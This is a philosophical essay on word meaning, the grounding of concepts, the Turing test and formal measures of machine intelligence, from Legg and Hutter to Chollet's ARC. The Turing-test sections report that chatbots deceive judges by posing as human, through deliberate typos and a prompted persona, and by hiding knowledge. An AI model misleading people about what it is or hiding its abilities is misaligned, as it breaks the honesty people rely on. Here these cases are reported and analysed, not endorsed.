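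The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore object that, if every belief affects meaning, two people share a concept only if they agree about everything. The robot and the buoy could not disagree about whether water is drinkable, because each would be talking about something else. Neither could change its mind, because the new belief would be about a different subject from the old one. People could not tell each other anything new, because they would understand each other only if they already had the same beliefs. Psychological explanations would also be undermined. We explain why thirsty people reach for a glass by saying that they believe it contains water, but on this view no two of them would have the same belief.

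The objection also applies inside NARS. The revision rule combines two judgments of the same statement, but if the meaning of "water" has changed between them, the statement may no longer be the same. The change will usually be small enough to ignore within one system, but the difference between two systems with separate histories may not be, so they should compare what they count as water before pooling their evidence.

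Block (1998), in *Holism*, lists three replies. Holists can talk about degrees of similarity instead of sameness, divide meaning into two factors, or accept that changing a belief and changing a meaning are not really different. Wang mainly relies on similarity. He says we can understand NARS because its conceptual system partly overlaps with ours, and that the overlap grows as speakers learn how others use a term. If the robot and the buoy agree that water flows, freezes and puts out fires, their concepts are similar even though they disagree about drinking it.

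It is harder to say how to measure similarity. The robot and the buoy may both relate "water" to "cold", but they agree only if "cold" means much the same to both. That depends on further relations, which raise the same question. Jackman writes in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis* that appeals to similarity and to two kinds of content have not entirely succeeded. Margolis and Laurence, who call instability perhaps the chief difficulty for holism, examine a proposal to give each symbol several meanings and argue that these would be unstable for much the same reason as a single meaning. Other philosophers hold that only some of a word's inferences fix its meaning, but they disagree about how to choose them.

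The reply from similarity works best if the two systems already have something in common. The robot and the buoy have the same inference rules, and if they carry the same type of thermometer, "cold" can start from the same readings. People have similar bodies and live in the same world. If a system shared neither our senses nor our surroundings, it would be much harder to say how close its concept of water was to ours. If concepts can be more or less similar, having the human concept of water is also a matter of degree.

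### Whether the buoy can be wrong about water

Suppose the buoy broadcasts to passing ships that water is rarely drinkable, which fits all the evidence it has. The sailors also use "water" for what they have in their tanks, so they may say the buoy is wrong about water, whatever it has experienced. Philosophers called externalists hold that meaning depends partly on the world or the community, and not only on what is in the speaker's head.

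The best-known argument for externalism, from Putnam's (1973) *Meaning and reference*, uses Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the liquid called "water" is XYZ instead of H2O. Imagined speakers from the two planets could know no chemistry and have had the same experience in every way they could notice. In Wang's theory meaning is a function of experience, so "water" means the same to both. In Putnam's view the meanings differ, because one speaker is talking about H2O and the other about XYZ.

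The robot and the buoy reverse this case. Their experience differs, so Wang would say "water" means something different to each. Putnam could say it means the same thing to both, provided they learned the word from people who use it for the same liquid.

Putnam also describes a division of linguistic labor, in which people can acquire a word without learning how to recognise what it applies to. The New Statesman (2025) gives the example of someone who can't tell mushrooms apart but still refers to the right fungi with the word "porcini", relying on experts to identify them. Similarly, a buoy that had learned "water" from oceanographers might refer to water even if its own tests for it were poor.

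In 1979, the philosopher Tyler Burge put more emphasis on the role of the community. He described a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. A doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge argued that the patient had held a false belief about arthritis, because the community's usage helped determine what he was thinking about.

Some philosophers still explain meaning by a speaker's own beliefs and inferences, so the philosopher Sawyer exaggerates when she is quoted in the New Statesman as saying "We're all externalists now." The strictly chemical version of externalism also has to explain Malt's finding that H2O content is a poor guide to which liquids people call water. Burge's version is easier to reconcile with that finding, because a community can group liquids by their source or use.

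Wang gives the community a role too. In a shorter version of his online book, he says speakers must follow common usage to communicate effectively, but that departures from it are inevitable and drive the evolution of language. In *Semantics*, a chapter on the theory behind NARS, he compares an unusual use of a term to a child's use of a word. Adults may call the child's usage wrong, but they can't say the word is meaningless to the child.

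He also allows that an observer who knows more than a system may call one of its strongest beliefs false, by which he means that the belief conflicts with wider experience. An externalist can go further and say that the buoy might be wrong even if no one ever found out. This disagreement is about truth as much as meaning, and the examples of the robot and the buoy can't settle it.

For practical purposes, people can ask separately what "water" means to the buoy and what it means in the language of the ships. Knowing what it means to the buoy helps to predict what the buoy will do, but a sailor needs to know what it means in the ships' language before relying on the buoy's broadcast. This approach resembles the two-factor reply to holism and has the same main difficulty: explaining how the two kinds of meaning fit together.

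### A wrong word and a bad inference

Correcting the buoy's use of "water" does not show that it reasons badly, because its frequency of 0.10 follows from its evidence. A second buoy might find 2 drinkable samples out of 20 and report a frequency of 0.90. Sailors with full tanks might find this answer more sensible, but the second buoy would have reasoned badly and agreed with them by luck. A third might count every sample twice and report a confidence of 0.98 when its evidence supports only 0.95. It would also be reasoning badly, even if it used "water" exactly as people do.

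An observer judging a machine's reasoning has to check whether the answer follows from the evidence the machine had. Judging its use of a public word also requires checking what other speakers apply the word to, so a machine can reason well and still misuse the word, or use the word correctly despite reasoning badly.

The first buoy's response to new evidence would reveal more than its first answer, as with the shipyard machine that backed away from the school bell. A buoy that reasons well will revise its answer or start to distinguish the two kinds of water when it is given records of tap-water tests.

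### Words learned from other words

The robot and the buoy have contact with water, but NARS in its basic form does not, because it receives only sentences. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that the symbols in such a system need grounding in something other than more meaningless symbols. Otherwise the system is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to further definitions.

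John Searle had raised a related objection with his Chinese room thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for matching Chinese characters with other characters. The replies may satisfy a Chinese speaker outside, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols is not enough for meaning.

Wang replies that the person in the room finds the Chinese characters meaningless because they are unconnected to the person's earlier experience, which includes a native language. A system that entered the room with no earlier experience would treat Chinese as its native language and build up meanings from how the characters relate to one another. He adds that NARS does not get meaning from nothing, because its inference rules define the inheritance relation. In his view, the older symbolic programs were ungrounded because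 their behaviour was largely independent of their experience, not because they lacked cameras or limbs. A stream of sentences also counts as experience, though a coarse kind.

This is a good answer to the claim that a symbol without a sensory link can have no role for a system, but it is less convincing on what the symbol is about. If NARS has only received sentences about water, their pattern doesn't guarantee that they describe water rather than something else with the same pattern. A camera would narrow the possibilities by adding relations to images. Wang agrees that it would enrich the concept, but he thinks the concept already has meaning without it. Harnad and Wang therefore disagree partly about whether a symbol must be about something outside a system to be meaningful to that system.

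Language models have made this disagreement more pressing because their experience is largely text that people wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a kind of holism, typically associated with these models, which holds that a word's meaning lies in its distribution among other words. A model trained only on text could learn that "water" often appears near "drink", "wet" and "tap" without encountering the things these words refer to. Critics object that such a model has learned only how people talk about water, not what it is.

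Under experience-grounded semantics, a language model's words have some meaning, because training relates them to one another in great detail. But while NARS stores what it has learned as statements with amounts of evidence, a language model stores it in numerical weights, so nobody can read off the model's extension or intension of "water". Most of the model's training also involves predicting existing text, whereas NARS is meant to form its relations as it interacts with an environment that can respond to it.

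An externalist can argue that a language model might refer to water through the people who wrote its training text, since they had drunk water, swum in it and analysed it. A speaker who knows little about mushrooms likewise refers to porcini through people who know more. But that speaker belongs to the community and can ask an expert or be corrected, and it is unclear whether training on a community's writing is enough to belong to it. The objection that a model lacks experience of what its words refer to applies less directly to the many recent models that learn from images and sound, or that act through software and receive the results.

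A text-only model has learned most of the relations people draw between "water" and other words but has never sampled any water, while the buoy has sampled water every day and has few of those relations. The buoy's word is more plausibly about water if grounding requires sensory contact, but the model's word is much closer to ours if meaning lies in how a word relates to other words.

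## Why having human concepts is taken for intelligence

Most people would probably say the text-only model is more intelligent than the buoy, because it talks about water as they do. They may be right, but the model's choice of words is weaker evidence than it seems. A person's use of words is a fairly good guide to how well they learn and solve problems. People judge machines the same way, and they doubt the intelligence of a machine that uses words oddly, as they would a person's.

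### Conversation as the test

An employer who talks to an applicant for an hour can often tell how well the applicant would cope with work they have never done. The applicant learned to discuss many subjects with the same memory and reasoning that the job would require, so discussing them well is evidence that they could learn the job.

Turing relied on a similar connection in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to discuss, and replaced it with a question about a game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden man and woman and has to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In most later versions, the interrogator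 has to tell a machine from a human.

In a passage that Wang quotes, Turing conceded that a machine's thinking might be "very different from what a man does", and called this a very strong objection to his proposal, the imitation game. He replied that the objection needn't trouble us if a machine plays the game well anyway. That reply doesn't cover machines that lose, which might still think, and Turing did not claim otherwise.

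According to *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, Turing always wrote of a "game", and later commentators changed the word to "test" as they began to treat the game as something like a definition of intelligence. If passing defines intelligence, then failing counts against a machine, an inference Turing had avoided.

### What French's questions detect

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) agreed with Turing that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent. But he argued that a machine could pass only if it had experienced the world as people do, so passing guarantees "culturally-oriented human intelligence" and the test is a poor measure of any other kind.

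He illustrates this with a story about two philosophers on a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. They can't agree on a definition of flight, so they decide to certify a machine as able to fly if they can't distinguish it from a seagull on a radar screen, however long they watch. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail this test, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and albatrosses. The philosophers admit that failing the test doesn't prove that something can't fly, but this leaves them with no way to recognise most things that fly.

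To show that Turing's test has the same defect, French describes questions he calls subcognitive, because the answers depend on associations people form without noticing. He lets the interrogator ask a sample of people these questions before the test. The candidate whose answers are closer to the sample's average is then almost certainly the human.

The first questions measure reaction times. People recognise "butter" as a word more quickly after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". A machine could match these timings only if it had the right strength of association between every pair of concepts the interrogator might choose. Some of these strengths depend on the order of events in ordinary life, such as breaking the eggs before putting a cake in the oven.

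French also includes questions that seem more intellectual, because a critic might object that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence and should not be part of the test. He asks candidates to rate "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, and "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear or as the surname of a glamorous film star. These words are not in any dictionary, so people judge them by what the sounds call to mind. "Flugly" suggests "ugly" but also "cuddly", which suits a teddy bear but not a film star.

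If the critic also objects to invented words, the interrogator can ask candidates to rate dry leaves as hiding places, radios as musical instruments or purses as weapons. No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but French thinks people might rate them about 4 out of 10. The household machine might rate a goat highly as a water tank, and the interrogator would then know at once that it was a machine.

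French sees no way to repair the test by banning such questions, because any test of intelligence should examine how candidates use categories and draw analogies, and questions about these depend on a lifetime of associations. Even a candidate's body affects the answers. French imagines a being just like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would have different associations with crawling, long trousers and crowded hallways, and an interrogator could discover this, though nobody thinks intelligence depends on where one's eyes are.

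If French is right, passing the Turing test is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary. A machine may fail because it lacks intelligence or only because it lacks a human past, and the result does not show which. French thinks every intelligent system needs some network of overlapping associations, but he sees no reason why it should be the same as ours. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he still held that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but called the test "too hard and too anthropocentric" for machine intelligence in general. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), he recommended that computers interact with people instead of imitating them.

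### Human associations without a human life

French's claim that only human experience could supply these associations met a challenge in 2001. The computer scientist Peter Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, put some of French's questions to a simple program that counted words on web pages. It used a search engine that indexed about 350 million pages. To rate "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear, it took the pages that contained both "bear" and "teddy", and calculated the proportion in which "bear" appeared near a word beginning with "Flu":

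rating score = pages with "bear" near "Flu…" and also "teddy" / pages with "bear" and "teddy"

Turney then rescaled the scores so that the lowest became 1 and the highest became 10. He fixed the method before he ran any searches and allowed himself only one attempt at each question.

| "Flugly" as a name for | Matching pages | All relevant pages | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 1 |
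| An accountant in a comic film | 4 | 21,682 | 2 |
| A teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 10 |

French had ranked the three names in the same order, though he thought "Flugly" suited the accountant better than the program's rating of 2 implies. The program also rated coconut shells as better musical instruments than radios, and radios as better than banana peels. People in an informal survey found the answers human-like.

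Some of this evidence is weak. The only page that connected "Flu…" with a glamorous actress was about an advertising campaign by a board of fluid milk processors. The program rated the smell of a wet bath towel a middling 5 because it found only three relevant pages, none of which described the smell as nice or bad. But Turney wanted to show only that a computer without a body could give human-like answers to such questions, and a rough demonstration is enough for that. Language models now learn from far more text by much better methods, so French's claim has become harder to defend.

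Turney agreed with French that the test is too strong and that an alien intellect would be bound to fail it. They disagreed about what passing requires. French's questions detect human associations, and a system can get at least some of these from what people have written. Turney's program had some of them and could do almost nothing else. French could fairly reply that his claim about sufficiency concerned success in an unlimited conversation, which is much more than a handful of good ratings.

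### What judges notice

Few people have hours to question a machine, and a short conversation is a much weaker test than a long one. *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) points out that a machine passes when the judge fails to find a difference. This could mean either that there was no difference worth finding or that the judge didn't know what to ask. For this reason, psychologists learn early in their training not to design experiments around the failure to detect something.

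Hayes and Ford also object that the game rewards pretence, and conclude that it calls for "an artificial con artist". They cite research suggesting that American women use more colour words than men, so a man imitating a woman should distinguish crimson from scarlet. He can do this by memorising how women use the words, even if he normally thinks of both colours as red. Similarly, a machine can produce the words that go with a human concept by working out what will convince the judge. The winner of the Loebner competition, a contest based on Turing's game, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and corrected it at human speed.

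Thirty years later, language models won a version of the game. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,023 five-minute games with 284 participants. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was human. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was prompted to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and 36% of the time without that persona.

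GPT-4.5 was the same network in both conditions, so any general intelligence it had was the same in both. The instructions changed its manner, and that was enough to double its success. Similarly, interrogators chose ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, as the human in 23% of its games, and chose GPT-4o, a far more capable language model playing without a persona, in 21%.

The interrogators' methods help explain this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they gave reasons for their choice, they most often mentioned the flow of the conversation or the witness's style, such as a typing error. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who noticed that a witness did not know something an AI should know. A language model has to hide some of its knowledge to pass as human with such an interrogator.

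Interrogators may be better at identifying a language model when they have more time. In Temtsin (2025), *A Rigorous Turing Test*, they could talk for as long as they liked, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. Temtsin says it is premature to claim that such models have passed the test, and suggests that short time limits explain the earlier successes. But Temtsin tested GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so the time limit may not account for the whole difference. The five-minute limit has little authority, since it comes from Turing's prediction about machines around the year 2000 and was not part of his criterion (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026, *Who are you?*).

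Jones and Bergen describe the game as fundamentally a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. They leave open whether it measures general intelligence. It has an advantage over fixed sets of questions because interrogators can follow up on a suspicious answer and a machine can't memorise the conversation beforehand. If a machine passed as human through weeks of questioning by experts who gave it unfamiliar problems, that would be strong evidence of intelligence. But most of that evidence would come from the problems it solved, and little from its human manner.

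Losing at imitation is weak evidence of lower intelligence, even among people. Wellyanto and colleagues ran a game in which interrogators had to identify someone they knew. They built a language-model system from ten years of one researcher's messages and had it compete with the researcher's friends at imitating the researcher. Interrogators preferred the system's imitation to the friend's in 7 of 10 rounds. Ten rounds are too few to rule out chance. But the friends had never read all those messages, so even the same result over a thousand rounds would not show that they were less intelligent than the system.

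### Human tests taken by machines

A score on an intelligence test is useful because it predicts things that aren't on the test. People who do well on one kind of puzzle tend to do better on other kinds and at school. Psychologists use the term "g factor" for the ability that seems to underlie success on all these tests, and they find it by analysing many people's scores on many tests.

These correlations hold among people with similar brains and backgrounds who have usually practised little for the test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that puzzle-solving of this kind at best correlates with one type of cognitive capacity in one species. A machine is not part of that population, so the correlations give no reason to expect that a machine with a high score will have other abilities.

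One example is Turney's word-counting program, which he designed to recognise synonyms. It scored 74% on 80 questions from a test of English for foreign students. A large sample of applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries had averaged 64.5%, which many universities reportedly considered adequate for admission. An applicant who scores 74% can probably also follow a lecture, write an essay and ask for directions to the library. The program could do none of this. Its score measured something about the program, but not the broader command of English that universities use the test to assess.

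Test designers also have no reason to include tasks that every candidate can do. An intelligence test doesn't check, for example, whether a candidate can remember why they came into the room. A machine could therefore outscore most people while lacking abilities that even the lowest-scoring person has. The tests also leave out tasks that no person can do. In *Human ≠ AGI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who observes that such tasks would be pointless in a test for people. If a machine's best abilities are of this kind, its score won't reflect them.

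A low score can mislead too. Suppose an examiner asks which of these holds water: a jug, a fence or a goat. The household machine would choose both the jug and the goat, and the examiner would mark it wrong. If a person with a normal upbringing gave that answer, the examiner might reasonably worry about their reasoning. But the machine's answer follows from its concept of water, so it is little evidence of how well the machine reasons.

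Researchers could give many AI systems many different tests and check whether success on one predicts success on the others. If it did, a score would again be evidence of wider ability, at least for systems of that type. But the correlations would still not hold for any new system trained on one test alone.

### From general to human-like

Even people who never mention Turing or IQ tests tend to picture general intelligence as human, because humans are the example they know best. Someone who wants to know whether a machine is generally intelligent needs a standard, so they ask whether it performs at a human level. They then look for human-like behaviour as a sign that it does.

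These substitutions do little harm with people, because most adults who can handle the usual range of adult tasks do so in roughly the same way and with similar weaknesses. Machines have no such common pattern. Goertzel, who treats the human level as only a convenient target, considers it hard to place all possible systems in a simple hierarchy and compare each one's level with the human level. If he is right, "human-level" may have no clear meaning for a system whose abilities are very different from ours.

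Yampolskiy argues that general and human-level intelligence are not equivalent. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. If some other agent can learn even one thing that no human can, then humans are not general in this sense, and neither is a machine limited to human abilities.

One of Yampolskiy's examples comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut these fibres in an infant and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. A learning program that didn't rely on this would be unaffected. Yampolskiy also mentions programs that estimate a person's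 age, sex and smoking status from photographs of the retina. This example is less convincing, because the fact that people can't do this now doesn't show that they could never learn to.

His definition is also very demanding. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that no finite system could achieve every goal in every environment, and LeCun himself concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Most people who use the term want it to apply to human beings. If generality is a matter of degree, people can have a great deal of it, and Yampolskiy's examples still show that another system could have a different or wider range.

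Yampolskiy tells a story in which "human-level" is confused with "human-like". A company announces a human-level AI, and a customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number. The AI fails at both. The company explains that most people can't do these things, so its AI can't either. Yampolskiy uses the story to separate human-level from general intelligence. But a human-level machine only has to do as well as people, and it can be better at arithmetic. The company has built human weaknesses into its machine as if the standard required them.

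Some definitions of artificial general intelligence also require a machine to resemble humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that the philosopher Susan Schneider describes a "Standard View", on which a machine has artificial general intelligence only if its behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. Schneider notes that even after fixing all the faults in today's chatbots, developers would have to "dumb down" the chatbots to meet this condition. She also warns that people who expect a human-like machine to arrive before a superhuman one may be caught off guard. Other researchers give careful reasons for using a human standard that do not depend on treating human concepts and general intelligence as the same thing.

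### Readers and fluent text

The linguist Emily Bender argues that people interpret text from a language model the same way they interpret text from a person. To understand a note on a kitchen table that reads "Back at six, soup on the stove", a reader works out who wrote it, roughly when, and what the writer wanted them to do. When people read a model's text, she argues, they imagine a speaker with beliefs and intentions, and so partly supply the meaning they find in it.

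Until recently, people who inferred intelligence from coherent writing were rarely wrong, because almost all of it had a human author. An early exception was the chatbot ELIZA, which people credited with human qualities although it only followed simple rules. Researchers now call this tendency the ELIZA effect. Fluent text from a modern model gives readers many more apparent signs of human qualities than ELIZA did.

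Bender's argument weakens one reason for believing that there is a mind behind the text, which is that there seems to be one. It doesn't show that there is no mind, because readers also imagine a mind behind a friend's letter, and they are right. It also doesn't show that a language model can't solve new problems. Testing that requires giving the model new problems and checking the results.

Readers assume that a machine that uses their words has their concepts, as well as a mind. Suppose a visitor and a household machine talk about water all winter, mentioning the kettle, the leaking pump and the frozen trough. Nearly everything the machine says would be true whether "water" had the visitor's meaning or its own, so the visitor would not notice a difference until somebody asked how much water there was in the kitchen. The machine's answer might then make the visitor think it had broken down,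 even though its concept had not changed. The visitor would first have overestimated how far the machine shared human concepts, and then underestimated its ability to reason.

### Strange mistakes

Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, have had a similar reception. Researchers found that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it in ways the human eye can't detect. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took such results to suggest that classifiers were not learning "the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, which looks real only from certain angles. Other critics concluded that the programs were not meaningfully intelligent.

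Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this conclusion assumes too much. They call an intelligence familiar to the extent that it works like ours, and strange to the extent that it doesn't. We should expect a strange system to fail at some things people can do, even if it does well overall. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the altered pictures that people can't see. So a classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle may be grouping pictures by a stable rule that no person uses.

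The critics still have a point if the classifier's job is to label pictures as people would, because then the mistake is a failure whatever rule produced it. But the failure is evidence about whether the classifier has the human concept of a strawberry, and only indirectly about its intelligence. A consistent rule behind the mistake is also limited evidence of intelligence, since a program can group pictures by a stable concept of its own and still be unable to do anything else.

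## Whether general intelligence can be measured without a human standard

A measure of general intelligence has to cover many kinds of task. Most researchers choose tasks that people do and compare the results with human scores. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid a human standard by defining a single measure for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, however different their senses and surroundings.

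An IQ score only places a person within a group of other people, so it would be unsuitable for machines. Some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the average would move with every advance in technology. Written instructions would also be unsuitable, since a machine may not understand any human language. Psychologists can't explain a task to a rat, so they reward it with food when it does what they want. Legg and Hutter use rewards in the same way. Their measure doesn't involve asking the household machine how much water is in the kitchen, so its unusual concept of water lowers its score only if that concept makes it act badly.

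### One sum over every environment

Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula for what they call universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess is one environment, with a reward for winning. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which this total can't exceed 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1.

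The Σ sums the results over every environment that a computer program could describe. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally, and the term 2^(−K(μ)) gives each one a weight. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight halves with each extra bit, so an environment with a complexity of 3 has a weight of 1/8, and one with a complexity of 6 has a weight of 1/64.

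Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, as part of intelligence. For example, an IQ test may ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Under these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights are hard to defend on practical grounds, since a simple environment need not be common or important.

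The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. An agent that records which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit regularities in many environments. It also scores higher than Deep Blue, which plays chess well but fails in nearly every other environment. AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computing power, scores highest. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank. They suggested that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain processes signals from human sense organs.

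Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter proposed generating environments at random, testing the agent in each and weighting the results. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) still described building a practical test as "not straightforward".

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so K depends on what Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. A machine with a built-in command for mazes needs only a short program to describe a maze, while another machine may need a longer one.

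Suppose agents A and B do equally well everywhere except in a maze and a tidal harbour. A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the harbour, while B scores 0.3 and 0.8. One reference machine has a command for mazes, which gives the maze a complexity of 3 and the harbour a complexity of 6. Another has a command for tides, which swaps the two complexities. On the first machine, the two environments add 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/64 to A's total, or about 0.116.

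| Reference machine | Complexity of maze | Complexity of harbour | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a command for mazes | 3 | 6 | 0.116 | 0.050 |
| Has a command for tides | 6 | 3 | 0.039 | 0.105 |

Agent A scores higher on the first machine and agent B on the second, although neither agent has changed. A's advantage in the maze equals B's advantage in the harbour, so the more intelligent agent is whichever one does better in the environment with the shorter description on that machine.

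The choice of reference machine matters in Legg and Hutter's formula because a three-bit change in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of eight, and most of the total weight lies on the shortest programs, where a few bits matter most. Mathematicians usually worry less about this choice, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed extra program, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant. For a program of a million bits, a few extra bits make no practical difference.

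Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents ranks higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, but they did not prove it. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be. Suppose AIXI, designed for one reference machine, begins by turning left. A second machine can put 99% of the weight on a world where turning left first means no reward for ever, and any other first move means full reward for ever. On the second machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts by turning right scores at least 0.99. With a suitable machine, any policy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, scores as close to the maximum as one likes. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective", even though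 Hutter helped to devise the measure.

Leike and Hutter also proved that if every computable environment counts, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. An agent with that advantage would rank higher on any reference machine, whatever the weights. No agent has it because, however foolish its rival is, some environment rewards that rival forever for doing what it would have done anyway and gives nothing to an agent that acts differently.

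The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say people should consider them unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Researchers could require one that a standard machine can simulate with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by calculating how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

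Legg and Hutter's measure avoids the human standard but requires an arbitrary choice of reference machine. That choice is not human-centred, since a machine with a command for tides favours agents that cope with tides, whether or not people care about tides.

### Chollet's case for human tasks

If ranking agents across every environment requires an arbitrary choice, researchers might do better to pick a smaller range of tasks and defend it openly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) does this with the tasks that matter to people.

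He starts by distinguishing having a skill from being able to acquire one. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

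Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks. A measurement has to account for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how far the new situations differ from those it has practised on. Suppose two machines learn to treat sick goats. The first has a veterinary textbook built in and practises on a thousand cases. The second starts with no knowledge of animals and practises on ten. If they end up equally good at treating goats they haven't seen before, the second is more intelligent.

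Like Wang's definition, Chollet's concerns how a system adapts, but Chollet adds that it has no meaning without a scope. He relies partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which any two optimisation methods do equally well on average when all possible problems are weighted equally. A method that does better than chance on some problems must therefore do worse than chance on others.

Chollet concludes that human intelligence is broad but specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions, find it much harder in three, and are effectively unable to do it in four. Chollet also concludes that the value of one range of abilities over another is subjective. People would have no interest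 in a system that shared none of their abilities, and wouldn't recognise it as intelligent.

He claims that researchers can meaningfully assess intelligence only on human-relevant tasks "at this time", though he does not deny that very different kinds of intelligence could exist or have value. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale and calls a human frame of reference both legitimate and necessary.

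The argument shows that a measure needs some scope, but it doesn't quite show that the scope must be human. An oceanographer could test how quickly a buoy learns to predict currents from salinity readings, a task nobody does unaided, and check the predictions against the actual currents. Chollet could answer that the result would be hard to interpret. When people have tried a task, their results show how much practice it normally takes, but nobody knows whether a buoy that needs forty days has learned quickly. Comparing several buoys would give a partial answer. Human tasks are therefore the most convenient scope at present, which is a good reason to use them but doesn't show that a measure must use them.

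Choosing human tasks also leaves some arbitrary elements in place. Chollet's formal definition, like Legg and Hutter's, assumes a fixed universal machine. It is also hard to tell how much experience a language model has had with any particular task when its training data include a large share of what people have written.

Chollet says that a test of general intelligence should avoid language, learned symbols such as arrows, and acquired concepts such as "cat" and "dog". It should assume only what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge. This includes expecting objects to persist and move as wholes, expecting some things to pursue goals, and having a sense of small numbers and simple geometry. People largely share this knowledge with other animals, especially other primates. In Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the test-taker works out a rule from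 a few example grids and applies it to a new one.

The household machine could in principle do well on ARC whatever it means by "water". But a system that didn't divide a scene into objects would struggle, and Chollet accepts that systems with fewer of the priors ARC assumes are at a disadvantage. "Object" is a concept too, so ARC still relies on human concepts, but only on a few basic ones instead of the thousands that people learn with their words.

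### When people want a human-like machine

Ying and colleagues give practical reasons for building machines that resemble people and for testing the resemblance. People work together by anticipating what others will do, and a machine that reasons as they do is easier to anticipate and less tiring to work with. For example, a farmer who asks a machine for ten litres of water in the goat's pen needs to know that it won't count the water in the goat's body.

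Human-like systems could also stand in for people in research, for instance by giving feedback on a pilot study before researchers recruit anyone. Ying and colleagues consider human answers indispensable for subjective questions, such as whether a joke is funny or an act is morally permissible. These questions have no single correct answer, so a system's answers can only be closer to or further from the range people give. They don't want every system to be human-like, since a program that proves theorems or predicts protein structures might well be worse if it copied human errors.

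All these reasons would hold even if human-likeness had nothing to do with general intelligence. They justify testing a farm assistant or a simulated survey participant against people, but not calling the result a measure of how intelligent the system is.

### A score built from human abilities

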